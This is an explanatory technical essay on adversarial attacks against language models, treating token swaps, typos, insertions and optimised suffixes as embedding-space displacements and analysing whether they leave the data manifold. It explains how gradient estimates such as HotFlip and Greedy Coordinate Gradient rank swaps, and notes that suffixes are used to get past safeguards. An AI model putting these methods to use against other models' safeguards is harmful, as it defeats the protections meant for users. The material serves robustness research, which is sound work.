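# Token edits as embedding-space perturbations, and what the manifold view explains about adversarial text

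## Tokens, embeddings, adversarial examples and manifolds

An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that a language model gives a wrong or unwanted output, although a human reader would see no reason for the output to change. Language models calculate with vectors (lists of numbers), so software first converts text into vectors, and editing the text moves the model's input from one point in a vector space to another. Much of the theory about adversarial texts concerns where edits move the input and how the model behaves there.

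*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a film review: "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". A neural sentiment classifier correctly labels the sentence negative, but replacing "good" with "terrific" switches the label to positive. For a human reader the insult is the same, perhaps a little sharper. Changing a single letter can also be enough. When "mood" was changed to "mooP" in a news item about the Soweto township, a topic classifier went from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

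How often a change of one or two words fools a classifier depends heavily on which substitutions are allowed. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, and changes of one or two words fooled the review classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) required only that the whole sentence stay close to the original on an automatic similarity score, so the new word did not have to be a near-synonym. Changing one word flipped the output of a classifier built on BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018) for 93.5% of the film reviews it had classified correctly. Human annotators thought that 93% of the altered reviews they checked kept their original label.

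Under either set of rules, a swap that a reader barely notices moves the input across the model's boundary between two answers. An explanation must identify what about the edited text's position in embedding space makes the model fail there.

### From text to a point in space

A tokeniser cuts a text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or character strings from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), a greeting becomes the three tokens "Hello", "world" and "!", with the index numbers 7592, 2088 and 999. A token's input embedding is the row at its index in the embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and $d$ columns. In most current models, the table's entries start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the model's weights. *Understanding Transformers and Attention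 Mechanisms* (2026) gives table sizes of about 128,000 rows by 8,192 columns for Meta's Llama 3 70B, and about 262,000 rows by 5,376 columns for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

A text of $n$ tokens thus becomes $n$ rows of $d$ numbers, and one can treat all $n \times d$ numbers as the coordinates of a single point. The three-token greeting in Llama 3 70B has 24,576 coordinates. Text can reach only some of the points in this space, because each position must hold one of the 128,000 rows of the embedding table. Three-token texts reach about $2 \times 10^{15}$ isolated points. A researcher with access to the model can place its input between these points by adding any vector to the embeddings (a continuous perturbation), but somebody typing into a chat window cannot.

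The input embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. The model's layers then mix information between positions, producing a contextual embedding of "bank" that depends on the words around it. Replacing "good" with "terrific" changes only one input embedding but can change the contextual embeddings at many positions. A geometric property of one kind of embedding need not hold for the other. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) give a similar warning about their own mathematics in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, where a sequence of individually embedded tokens is a different object from the embedding of the whole sequence.

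Some models, including the topic classifier that failed on "mooP", compute each word's vector from its letters instead of looking it up in a table, so any string gets a vector. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words with the most similar vectors were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals", and "local" was not among the nearest five.

### What counts as a small change

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ to the pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

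$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

with every pixel kept in its legal range. The expression $\|r\|_2$ is a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. This one is ordinary length: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root. The changes they found were nearly invisible, and yet AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every one of the altered pictures they displayed an ostrich.

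Whether a change fools a classifier depends on its direction as well as its size, which is part of the appeal of a geometric explanation. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise had made the digits hardly readable, while much smaller changes chosen to fool it reduced its accuracy to zero.

Later work on images mostly fixes a size limit $\epsilon$ and counts any wrong answer within it, so an adversarial example is an $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and $\|x-x'\| \leq \epsilon$. This definition carries over to text except for what counts as a small change. An edit can't move a word halfway from "good" to "terrific", and the several distance measures used for text are not consistent with one another.

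The simplest measure is edit distance, the number of characters or words that differ. It suits character-level attacks, which insert, delete or replace letters as a typist might by accident. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters in a news item and needed to change 4.18% on average. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered items. Edit distance is a poor guide for whole words, because changing "good" to "bad" is also a single edit but should change a classifier's answer.

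Word-substitution attacks, which search for replacement words that change the output, therefore need a measure of meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) asked that the altered text keep its meaning, be fluent, and get the same label from human readers. Their attack, TextFooler, approximates these criteria automatically with word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, a part-of-speech check, and a similarity score between the whole original and altered sentences. In one film review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". Replacing about 17% of the words reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

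Likelihood is another measure of how close two texts are. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) required the original and edited texts to have similar averaged word vectors and similar probabilities under a separate language model. In its spam example, "application" became "petition" and "accepted" became "recognized", among other swaps. The classifier's output went from certainty that the message was spam to an 89% probability that it was not. "Your petition has been recognized" is odd English for a loan offer, but a reader would still see that the message is spam.

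Researchers disagree about whether these automatic stand-ins preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues report that human labels for original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time. When Xu and colleagues showed TextFooler's film reviews to their own annotators, only 69% of the reviews kept their original label. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust!* that between 96% and 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed do not preserve meaning. Part of the gap arises because they had people assess individual word substitutions, and a sentence can keep its overall label even when one word in it is wrong. (In one of Jin and colleagues' own examples, a man who "shows" the ransom money becomes one who "testify" it.) Still, a fair share of published adversarial texts have probably lost the original meaning. The problem persists with newer models. *Rubric-Conditioned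 LLM Grading* (2026) found that synonym substitution made a language model less reliable at marking student answers than typos did, but in some of the failures the "synonym" had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

None of these measures suits an adversarial suffix well. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by optimisation, that an attacker appends to a prompt to change the model's behaviour, typically to get past its safeguards. It leaves the original words unchanged, but it usually looks like gibberish, which sharply lowers the likelihood of the text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no meaningful limit on size exists for attacks on safeguards. An altered photograph of a cat has to stay close to the original for the model's error to prove anything, whereas a harmful output is a failure whatever prompt led to it. This matters for any geometric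 theory, because claiming that a model fails near natural text is very different from claiming that it fails somewhere.

### The sheet of paper

A sheet of paper hanging in a room is a manifold, a surface that looks flat from close by. Locating a speck of dust in the air takes three numbers, but locating an ink spot on the sheet takes only two: how far along and how far up. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is therefore two, even if it is curled into a tube. At the ink spot, two independent directions run along the paper (the tangent directions), and one points straight out of it (the normal direction). Any short move away from the spot is the sum of a tangential part and a normal part.

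Suppose that the vectors of natural text lie near such a surface, the data manifold, in a space with thousands of coordinates. Coordinates chosen at random almost never give anything like a sentence, so it is reasonable to expect real text to occupy a thin part of the space. Unlike in the room, far more directions then lead off the surface than along it. A surface of intrinsic dimension 50 in a space of 4,096 coordinates has 50 tangent directions at each point and 4,046 normal ones.

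One can estimate intrinsic dimension by counting the data points within a distance $r$ of a chosen point. Doubling the radius of a circle drawn on the sheet quadruples the area inside it, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The count likewise grows roughly as $r^k$, where $k$ is the local dimension, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$ gives a line of slope $k$. Robinson and colleagues did this with the tokens around "#" in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and got a slope of about 53, far below the hundreds of coordinates in each of its vectors. A manifold in the strict sense also has the same dimension throughout and no sharp points or pinches, so a sheet with a piece of string glued to it is not a manifold.

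It also matters which vectors are supposed to form the surface. They may be single input embeddings in $d$ dimensions, whole inputs in $n \times d$ dimensions, or contextual embeddings at some layer. An edit could stay close to the surface in one of these spaces and leave it in another.

### Gradients, and training against attacks

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each coordinate, how fast the loss would rise if that coordinate increased slightly. Together, these rates give the direction of steepest increase. A small move changes the loss by approximately the sum, over all coordinates, of the gradient times the move in that coordinate.

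The sum can be large even when each term is tiny. If each of the greeting's 24,576 coordinates moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the loss, and the rates average 0.1, the loss rises by about 2.5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that this roughly linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples.

In text, the gradient can only guide the choice among available tokens, but it does help find more disruptive swaps. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared gradient-chosen token swaps with random swaps at the same positions in six models, and the gradient-chosen swaps disturbed the output more in every comparison. In GPT-2, the only model with internal measurements for this test, they also increased the estimated intrinsic dimension of the representations more than random swaps did.

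Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step. Whenever the total perturbation exceeds the allowed size, PGD moves it back to the nearest point within the limit. This suits pixels, but when applied to embeddings it will nearly always end at a point that corresponds to no text.

Adversarial training uses such perturbations as a defence by training the model on inputs altered to raise its loss, paired with the correct answers. For text, developers can add noise to the embeddings or edit the text itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried both on their news classifier. Their letter-changing attack succeeded 98.16% of the time against the undefended model, 87.43% after training on embedding noise, and 69.32% after training on real letter changes. The comparison favours the real edits because the test used the same kind of edit, but it is an early sign that robustness in embedding space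 may only partly carry over to text.

### Four accounts of the failures

One explanation of adversarial edits is geometric: they push the input or its representation off the data manifold, into regions where training did not determine the model's behaviour. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists this among the explanations for images. A competing explanation is that adversarial texts are ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong, for instance because, as Kuleshov and colleagues argue, a large vocabulary and a limited training set leave many tokens correlated with a label by accident. Robinson and colleagues argue that token embeddings do not form a manifold, and expect unstable outputs when a prompt contains tokens where the geometry is irregular. The last explanation is that an edit causes failures inside the network by changing the features the model computes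 and by changing attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions.

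## How an edit to the text becomes a displacement in embedding space

All four accounts depend on where an edit moves the model's input. When one token replaces another, the movement can be calculated exactly from the embedding table. Insertions, typos and suffixes change the number of tokens, so measuring the movement requires first choosing which parts of the two texts to compare.

### Replacing one token

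Software normally finds a token's input embedding by looking up a row of the embedding table. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table gives the same row. The vector has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) write the embeddings of a whole text as the product $SE$, where $S$ has one one-hot row per token and $E$ is the embedding table.

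If an edit replaces token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$, only row $i$ of $S$ changes. Subtracting the original embeddings from the edited ones gives the displacement:

$$\Delta = S'E - SE = (0,\ \dots,\ 0,\ E(b)-E(a),\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0)$$

Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ changes only the $i$-th block of $d$ coordinates, and it changes that block by $E(b)-E(a)$ regardless of the rest of the text. BERT and GPT-2 also add a position vector to each input embedding, but it is the same for $a$ and $b$ at position $i$, so it cancels. The change stays at position $i$ until the first layer that mixes information between positions. In GPT-2 and most current chat models, it then spreads only to later positions, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

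With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, each position allows $|V|-1$ replacements. The three-token greeting in Llama 3 70B therefore has about 384,000 single-token displacements, whereas a continuous perturbation can change its 24,576 coordinates by any amount. Swaps at different positions change different blocks of coordinates, so their displacements are perpendicular and their lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem. For example, two swaps with displacements of length 3 and 4 give a total displacement of length 5.

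In a made-up model with three coordinates per token, let $E(\text{good}) = (2,1,0)$ and $E(\text{fine}) = (2,0,1)$. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was fine" adds $(0,-1,1)$ to the last three of the input's twelve coordinates and leaves the other nine unchanged. The length of this displacement is $\sqrt{0+1+1}$, or about 1.41.

The gaps between the points that text can reach make it harder to prove that a classifier withstands small edits. A common method from image research sets a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, then checks the whole box of inputs within those limits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if any one character may change at any position, the box must allow every character at every position. It then contains every text of that length. In the toy model, a box around "good good" and its one-word variants also contains "fine fine", which is two swaps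 away, and points such as $(2,1,1)$ that match no word.

### Predicting the effect of a swap from the gradient

Suppose that at the last position of "the film was good" the gradient of the loss is $(0.5,-0.3,0.4)$. Multiplying it by the displacement, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up gives

$$0.5\times 0 + (-0.3)\times(-1) + 0.4\times 1 = 0.7,$$

so the predicted rise in the loss is 0.7. A continuous perturbation of the same length could do better by following the gradient exactly. It would add $(1,-0.6,0.8)$, for a predicted rise of 1.0, but it would end at $(3,0.4,0.8)$, where the model has no word. The swap to "fine" achieves 70% of that.

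HotFlip uses this calculation to rank possible edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues write a swap as a vector in one-hot coordinates, with $-1$ at the old token and $+1$ at the new one. Their estimate of the change in the loss $J$ is then a difference between two partial derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = g_i\cdot\big(E(b)-E(a)\big),$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the one-hot entry for $b$ at position $i$, and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the input embedding there. The two sides are equal because each embedding is a one-hot vector times the table. (HotFlip's main target reads characters instead of words, but the algebra is the same.) One pass forward through the model and one backward give $g_i$ at every position, and from these one can score every possible swap. Measuring the effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for each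 swap, or about 384,000 passes for the greeting.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies the same formula to a problem unrelated to attacks, dividing a reward among the tokens of a model's answer. It multiplies the gradient of the reward by the difference between each token's embedding and a baseline embedding.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the old token to the new one. A fuller expansion of the loss has a further term for the change in the gradient:

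$$J(x+\delta) = J(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \dots$$

Here $\delta$ is the displacement and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. HotFlip keeps only the term with $g$. Doubling the step doubles that term but quadruples the curvature term, so the error grows faster than the prediction. If $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is $-1$ for the swap from "good" to "fine", the true rise in the loss is $0.7-0.5=0.2$. Halfway there, the prediction would have been 0.35 and the true rise 0.225. An attacker targeting an image classifier can respond to a poor estimate by taking a shorter step and recalculating the gradient, but a token swap must make the whole displacement at once. When Ebrahimi and colleagues combine several swaps, they recalculate the gradient between them, which corrects for the swaps already made but not for the curvature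 along the next one.

It is less clear how inaccurate the estimate is in practice. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used it in *GlitchMiner* to search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary items that make a model behave erratically, for instance by failing to repeat them when asked. From each starting token, their search considered only the $K$ nearest tokens in embedding space, 32 by default. The search generally found fewer glitch tokens as $K$ increased, which they attribute to the estimate getting worse with distance. That is plausible, but they measured how many glitch tokens the search found, not the error of the estimate. According to the paper, earlier work had found that glitch tokens often cluster in embedding space. If so, searching nearby would find more of them even if the estimate were equally accurate everywhere.

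Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate more directly while searching for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For 50 such features, they replayed earlier searches and tried new swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranking, whereas an accurate estimate would have clustered them near the top. The largest improvements did come disproportionately from the top. When the team drew swaps from tokens to which the model assigned high probability, some of the useful ones had very poor gradient ranks, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

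I would not conclude from this that the gradient is useless.

The 1,024 candidates were already about the top-ranked 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled swaps from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens did produce more improvements. *How Perturbations Propagate* likewise found that gradient-chosen swaps disturb a model's output more than random ones. The gradient seems fairly good at separating promising tokens from hopeless ones but bad at ranking the promising ones.

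The error is not always large, however. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The experiment shrank the internal vector of one token at one layer and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Over eight worked maths solutions, the gradient predicted the median drop to within about 10%. This accuracy may not carry over to token swaps, which usually change a vector's direction as shrinking does not, and a median can hide large individual errors. Still, the result illustrates that the error depends on the curvature along the path as well as the length of the step.

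### Insertions and deletions

Adding "um" to the front of a prompt pushes every original token one place to the right, so a position-by-position comparison of the two texts compares each token with its neighbour. If the embeddings of neighbouring tokens are typically a distance $s$ apart, the shift alone displaces a 59-token prompt by about $s\sqrt{59}$. This is nearly eight times the displacement from swapping a single token, and as large as if every token had been replaced.

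Models hardly react to such edits. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know" into grade-school maths problems, which lengthened them from 59 to 63 tokens on average in a test with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This is probably partly because many current models encode position through the distance between tokens, and the distances within a passage stay the same when the whole passage moves along by one place. The huge displacement comes from the way the comparison numbers the blocks, and is a poor measure of the change in what the model receives.

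The same problem arises with letters in HotFlip, on a smaller scale. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion or deletion as a chain of character swaps that runs to the end of the word. Their classifier pads each word to a fixed length, so the shift does not affect the next word. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" turns *l* into *o*, *o* into *w*, and so on, for seven swaps. Each swap contributes one $-1$ and one $+1$ in one-hot coordinates, so a chain of $N$ swaps has length $\sqrt{2N}$, which is 3.74 for this deletion and 1.41 for a single changed letter. They divide the estimated change in the loss by this length, because otherwise an edit could score highest merely by shifting many letters and adding up many small terms. The resulting score estimates how much the loss will rise per unit of distance, rather than in total.

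A different remedy is to align the two texts first, and then to measure only what differs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods that limit how fast a model's output can change, notes that the usual norms do not directly apply to text and describes two distances that do. One is Levenshtein distance, the edit distance for characters. ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty) extends the idea to sequences of vectors, and so works on embeddings. For sequences $A$ and $B$ with first vectors $a_1$ and $b_1$, it is

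$$d(A,B)=\min\begin{cases}\|a_1\|+d(A_{2:},B)\\ \|b_1\|+d(A,B_{2:})\\ \|a_1-b_1\|+d(A_{2:},B_{2:})\end{cases}$$

where $A_{2:}$ is $A$ without its first vector. At each step one may leave a vector unmatched and pay its full length, or match two vectors and pay the distance between them. The cheapest complete alignment gives the answer. When one sequence runs out, the remaining vectors in the other each cost their full length.

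In the toy model, suppose "fine" is added to the front of "good fine good fine". In a position-by-position comparison, four blocks each change by 1.41 and a fifth appears with length 2.24, for a total of 7.89. The ERP alignment pairs the four original words with themselves and leaves only the new word unmatched, for a total of 2.24.

This distance allows guarantees that fixed-length comparisons cannot give. One character edit can move the embeddings by at most the length of the longest embedding or the distance between the two embeddings furthest apart, whichever is larger. Abad Rocamora and colleagues combine this limit with similar ones for the later layers to bound how much one edit can narrow the classifier's lead for its chosen answer. If the lead is larger than the bound, no single edit can change the answer. On news items, they could certify that 38.80% would be correctly classified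 after any single-character edit, and 13.93% after any two. There is no reason to expect comparable figures for a large language model, because these were small convolutional classifiers trained specifically to keep the bound low.

### Typos that change the tokens

In a model that processes text letter by letter, a typo can change a single input character. Most language models process larger pieces, and a typo can change how the tokeniser splits the word. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "explains" becoming "expkains". A typical model's vocabulary has a token for "explains" but none for "expkains", so the tokeniser has to build the misspelled word from fragments, which may be rare. In their maths problems, typing errors in 10% of the words raised the average length from 59 to 62 tokens and reduced the models' accuracy far more than the fillers did.

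Suppose that the tokeniser cuts "expkains" into "exp", "k" and "ains", that every embedding has length $r$, and that any two are a distance $s$ apart. The alignment with the smallest total distance matches "explains" with one of the fragments and leaves the other two unmatched, which gives a distance of $s+2r$. Replacing "explains" with a different word moves the input only $s$. When $s$ equals $r$, a typo that a reader might not notice therefore moves the input three times as far as a change of word. Nothing in training required the embedding of "explains" to be near that of "exp", so similar spelling does little to reduce the distance. If the typo produces another common word, as when "from" becomes "form", the edit swaps one token for another and the distance is again $s$.

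Alignment must match one original token to several new ones. Zhu and colleagues needed this matching for experiments in which they copied embeddings and attention patterns from the clean text into a run on the misspelled one. They used difflib, a standard Python tool that finds matching stretches in two sequences. The geometry does not determine whether the embedding of "explains" should replace that of "exp", that of "ains", or neither, so the result depends on the alignment tool.

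Paraphrases are the hardest case. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists them as one of four common types of adversarial change, alongside character edits, word substitutions and appended phrases. When a paraphrase rewrites a whole sentence, the best alignment may match only a few function words, and the total distance mostly reflects how many words differ. Comparing a single vector for each whole text, taken from a later layer, may then make more sense than comparing input embeddings.

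### Suffixes

An adversarial suffix leaves the original tokens in place and adds new ones after them. If the prompt has $n$ tokens and the suffix has $m$, the original prompt is a point with $n\times d$ coordinates and the attacked prompt is a point with $(n+m)\times d$. Subtracting one from the other requires padding the original with $m$ extra blocks of $d$ coordinates, and the size of the displacement depends on the values chosen for those blocks.

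Filling the $m$ empty positions with zeros makes the displacement equal to the suffix's own embeddings, with a length of $r\sqrt{m}$ if each embedding has length $r$. ERP distance also compares unmatched tokens with zero, but it adds their lengths directly, which gives $mr$. Many models have a special padding token, and using its embedding instead of zeros gives a length of $s\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the distance from the padding token to a typical suffix token. Models are normally set to ignore padding, so under this choice the attack both changes the vectors and makes the model attend to them. Zero vectors that the model does not ignore can change its output even before a suffix is added.

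Methods that find suffixes by optimisation avoid the question in practice. The best-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts from an initial string and swaps tokens one at a time, as Cardoso and colleagues describe it. Every step is therefore an ordinary token swap with a well-defined displacement, and the same gradient estimate applies. But the sum of all the steps gives the distance from the arbitrary initial string, not from the prompt a user would have typed.

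Saying that a suffix moves the input a long way means little without a reference point. With zero padding, adding a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request produces a displacement with the same norm as the original input. Adding the same suffix to a 2,000-token document produces a displacement with 10% of the original input's norm.

### Is an edit small?

Adversarial training in embedding space usually limits the perturbation to a ball around the original embeddings. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this ball is too small to contain real attacks, so attackers who replace words reach regions that the training never covered. According to the paper, the usual radius is 0.5, but a word swap moves the embedding much farther, by a distance that depends on the pair of words, so it is hard to choose a suitable limit in advance.

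They support the comparison with an argument and a diagram, not with measured distances, and a radius of 0.5 means nothing until one knows how long the embeddings are. The rule that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for word swaps allows a rough check. They accepted a replacement only if its cosine similarity to the original word (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) was above 0.8. For two vectors of equal length $r$ with cosine $c$, the distance is

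$$s = r\sqrt{2-2c},$$

which comes to $0.63r$ when $c$ is 0.8. Even a swap at the edge of this fairly strict rule therefore moves the token by 63% of its own length. In the toy model, "good" and "fine" have a cosine of exactly 0.8 and a length of 2.24, and the distance of 1.41 between them is nearly three times the radius. A ball of radius 0.5 would reach "fine" only if the embeddings were shorter than about 0.79. The limit is also tighter than it looks when it applies to the whole input, because a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over 100 tokens moves each of them by only 0.05.

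Formento and colleagues also report results that partly fit their argument. Under attack by TextFooler, an undefended BERT classified 13.8% of film reviews correctly. Training with embedding perturbations, using a method called FreeLB++, raised this to 16.4%, and their own method, which trains on actual word substitutions, raised it to 39.0%. But adding TextFooler's altered reviews to the training data gave 11.8%, slightly worse than no defence, even though these examples contained displacements of the right size. Most of the gain from their own method probably comes from the fact that it also pulls the model's internal representations of clean and altered reviews towards each other.

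A larger ball can also let in words with the wrong meaning. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so a ball wide enough to reach the synonyms of "good" may also reach "bad". Formento and colleagues note that in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, a word's neighbours can include its opposites, as with "east" and "west". TextFooler's synonym vectors keep opposites apart, but the model under attack has its own embedding table, so swapping two words that are close in TextFooler's vectors can still move the model's input a long way.

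Measured against the whole input, the same swap looks modest. If each of $n$ tokens has an embedding of length $r$, the input as a whole has length $r\sqrt{n}$, and a swap of length $s$ changes it by the fraction

$$\frac{s}{r\sqrt{n}}.$$

In a text of 100 tokens, one swap with $s=r$ moves the input by 10% of its norm. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same swap moves the input by 1%, though the edited token moves just as far. Swapping $k$ tokens multiplies the percentage by $\sqrt{k}$. TextFooler replaced about 17% of the words in its film reviews. With $s=r$ and one token per word, that would move the input by about 41% of its norm, regardless of the review's length.

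Both measures are correct but suit different purposes. The change relative to the whole input measures how close two complete texts are as points in the $n\times d$ space. The reliability of the gradient depends on the absolute length of the step and the curvature along it, so a swap's effect does not become easier to predict just because 9,999 other tokens stay the same.

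## How the displacement is split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts

Whether a displacement leaves the data manifold depends on its direction as well as its length. At the original text's embedding, the surface has $k$ tangent directions. Take $k$ perpendicular vectors of length one that run along the surface there, and make them the columns of a matrix $T$. The matrix $P=TT^{\top}$ then projects any displacement $\delta$ onto the tangent space, which gives

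$$\delta = P\delta + (I-P)\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The on-manifold component is $P\delta$, and the off-manifold component is $(I-P)\delta$. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $\delta$, and one can express each as a share of the total.

Suppose the data manifold in the toy model is the plane of the first two coordinates. The word "good", at $(2,1,0)$, lies on this plane. Swapping it for "fine" adds $(0,-1,1)$, which splits into an on-manifold component $(0,-1,0)$ and an off-manifold component $(0,0,1)$. Each has length 1, so half of the displacement's squared length is off-manifold. The gradient estimate of the rise in loss splits the same way. With the earlier gradient, $(0.5,-0.3,0.4)$, the on-manifold component contributes 0.3 and the off-manifold component 0.4.

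The swap ends one unit off the plane, even though "fine" is an ordinary word with its own row in the embedding table. A different plane, through the origin, "good" and "fine", would contain the whole displacement and make the off-manifold component zero. Whether a swap counts as off-manifold therefore depends on the fitted surface.

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the split during training. It measures the tangential component of each altered image and adjusts the limit on that image's perturbation size accordingly. The reasoning is that perturbations with a large normal component distort the classifier's boundary and reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

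### Curvature and whole-word jumps

The tangent space approximates a curved surface well only near the point where they touch. On a circle of radius 1, the tangent at $(1,0)$ is vertical. Moving 0.1 radians around the circle from there gives a displacement with 0.25% of its squared length off-manifold. Moving a quarter of the way around gives the displacement $(-1,1)$, and the split counts half of its squared length as off-manifold, although both endpoints lie on the circle. The split can also make the opposite error, since a step of length 1 straight up from $(1,0)$ is entirely tangential but ends at $(1,1)$, which is 0.41 away from the circle.

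For two points on a circle of radius $R$ that are a distance $s$ apart, the normal part of the displacement is $s^2/2R$. Halving the distance quarters the normal part, so it becomes negligible over small steps, which PGD can take but a token swap cannot.

The split can count part of a swap as off-manifold even when both words lie on the manifold, and the distances from the previous section give a sense of how large that part is. If all embeddings lay exactly on a sphere of radius $r$, a swap of length $0.63r$ (a cosine of 0.8) would have a normal part of $0.2r$, and the split would count about 10% of its squared length as off-manifold. For a swap of length $r$, the figure would be 25%.

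For long jumps, a safer measure is the projection error, the distance from the edited vector to the nearest point on the surface. It is zero for the quarter-turn around the circle and 0.41 for the straight step. It needs to be compared with the projection error of the original text, because natural text also lies some way off any fitted surface.

### Three objects called "the manifold"

Researchers use the term "data manifold" for different objects, and a token swap cannot leave all of them.

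One possible manifold is the cloud of single-token embeddings, with one point in $d$ dimensions for each vocabulary item. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) treats BERT's token embeddings as a data manifold in this sense. Every replacement token, including the fragments of a misspelled word and the tokens of a gibberish suffix, is a row of the embedding table and therefore a point in the cloud. Only a continuous perturbation can produce a vector outside it. A token may lie off a smooth surface fitted to the cloud, as "fine" does, but editing the text does not change the token's position.

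Natural token sequences form a separate set, whose points have $n\times d$ coordinates. "The film was the" consists entirely of common tokens, but hardly anyone would write it as a complete review. If the single-token embeddings lay on a surface of dimension $k$, all sequences of $n$ tokens would lie on a surface of dimension $nk$, and natural text would occupy a small part of it. A swap leaves the set of natural sequences when it produces text that people would not write, such as TextFooler's man who "testify" the ransom money. Determining whether this has happened requires a judgement about language in addition to the embedding table, for instance from human readers or from the probability that another model assigns to the text.

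The term can also refer to the set of contextual embeddings at some layer. To construct this set, one runs natural texts through the model and collects a vector from each. The set depends on the layer and position chosen.

If the set at a layer contained the vectors of all natural texts, it would by definition include the vector of any edited text that is still natural. Only the vectors of unnatural texts could fall outside it, and even those might fall inside, because the layers might give a garbled sentence the same vector as an ordinary one.

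In practice, researchers fit a surface to a limited sample, such as the film reviews in a training set. A natural edited text can land off the fitted surface because the sample contained nothing like it. So when an adversarial text appears to be off the manifold of contextual embeddings, either the text is odd or the sample was too narrow, and we can't tell which from the measured distance.

### What chance alone would produce

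Most directions in a high-dimensional space point away from a low-dimensional surface. To see how strong this effect is, draw a direction at random in $d$ dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first $k$ coordinates run along the surface. No coordinate is special, so each accounts for $1/d$ of the squared length on average. The on-manifold share is therefore $k/d$ on average, and the off-manifold share is

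$$1-\frac{k}{d}.$$

For a surface of dimension 50 in BERT's 768 dimensions, a random displacement is on average 6.5% on-manifold and 93.5% off-manifold. About 95% of random displacements have an off-manifold share between 91% and 96%. A finding that adversarial displacements are 93% off-manifold would therefore not distinguish them from random noise.

Work on images shows how much this baseline matters. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold of natural images. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They found a set of tangent directions by slightly changing each number in the code and rebuilding the image. They then used PGD to find adversarial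 perturbations and compared the length of each with the length of its tangential part.

The average ratios were 3.68 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 5.59 for small photographs (CIFAR10) and 5.5 for larger photographs (ImageNet). For random directions, they calculated ratios of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 7, 4.89 and 6.48. Squaring and inverting these ratios gives approximate shares of the squared length:

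| Images | Dimension of fitted surface | Coordinates per image | Off-manifold share, adversarial | Off-manifold share, random |
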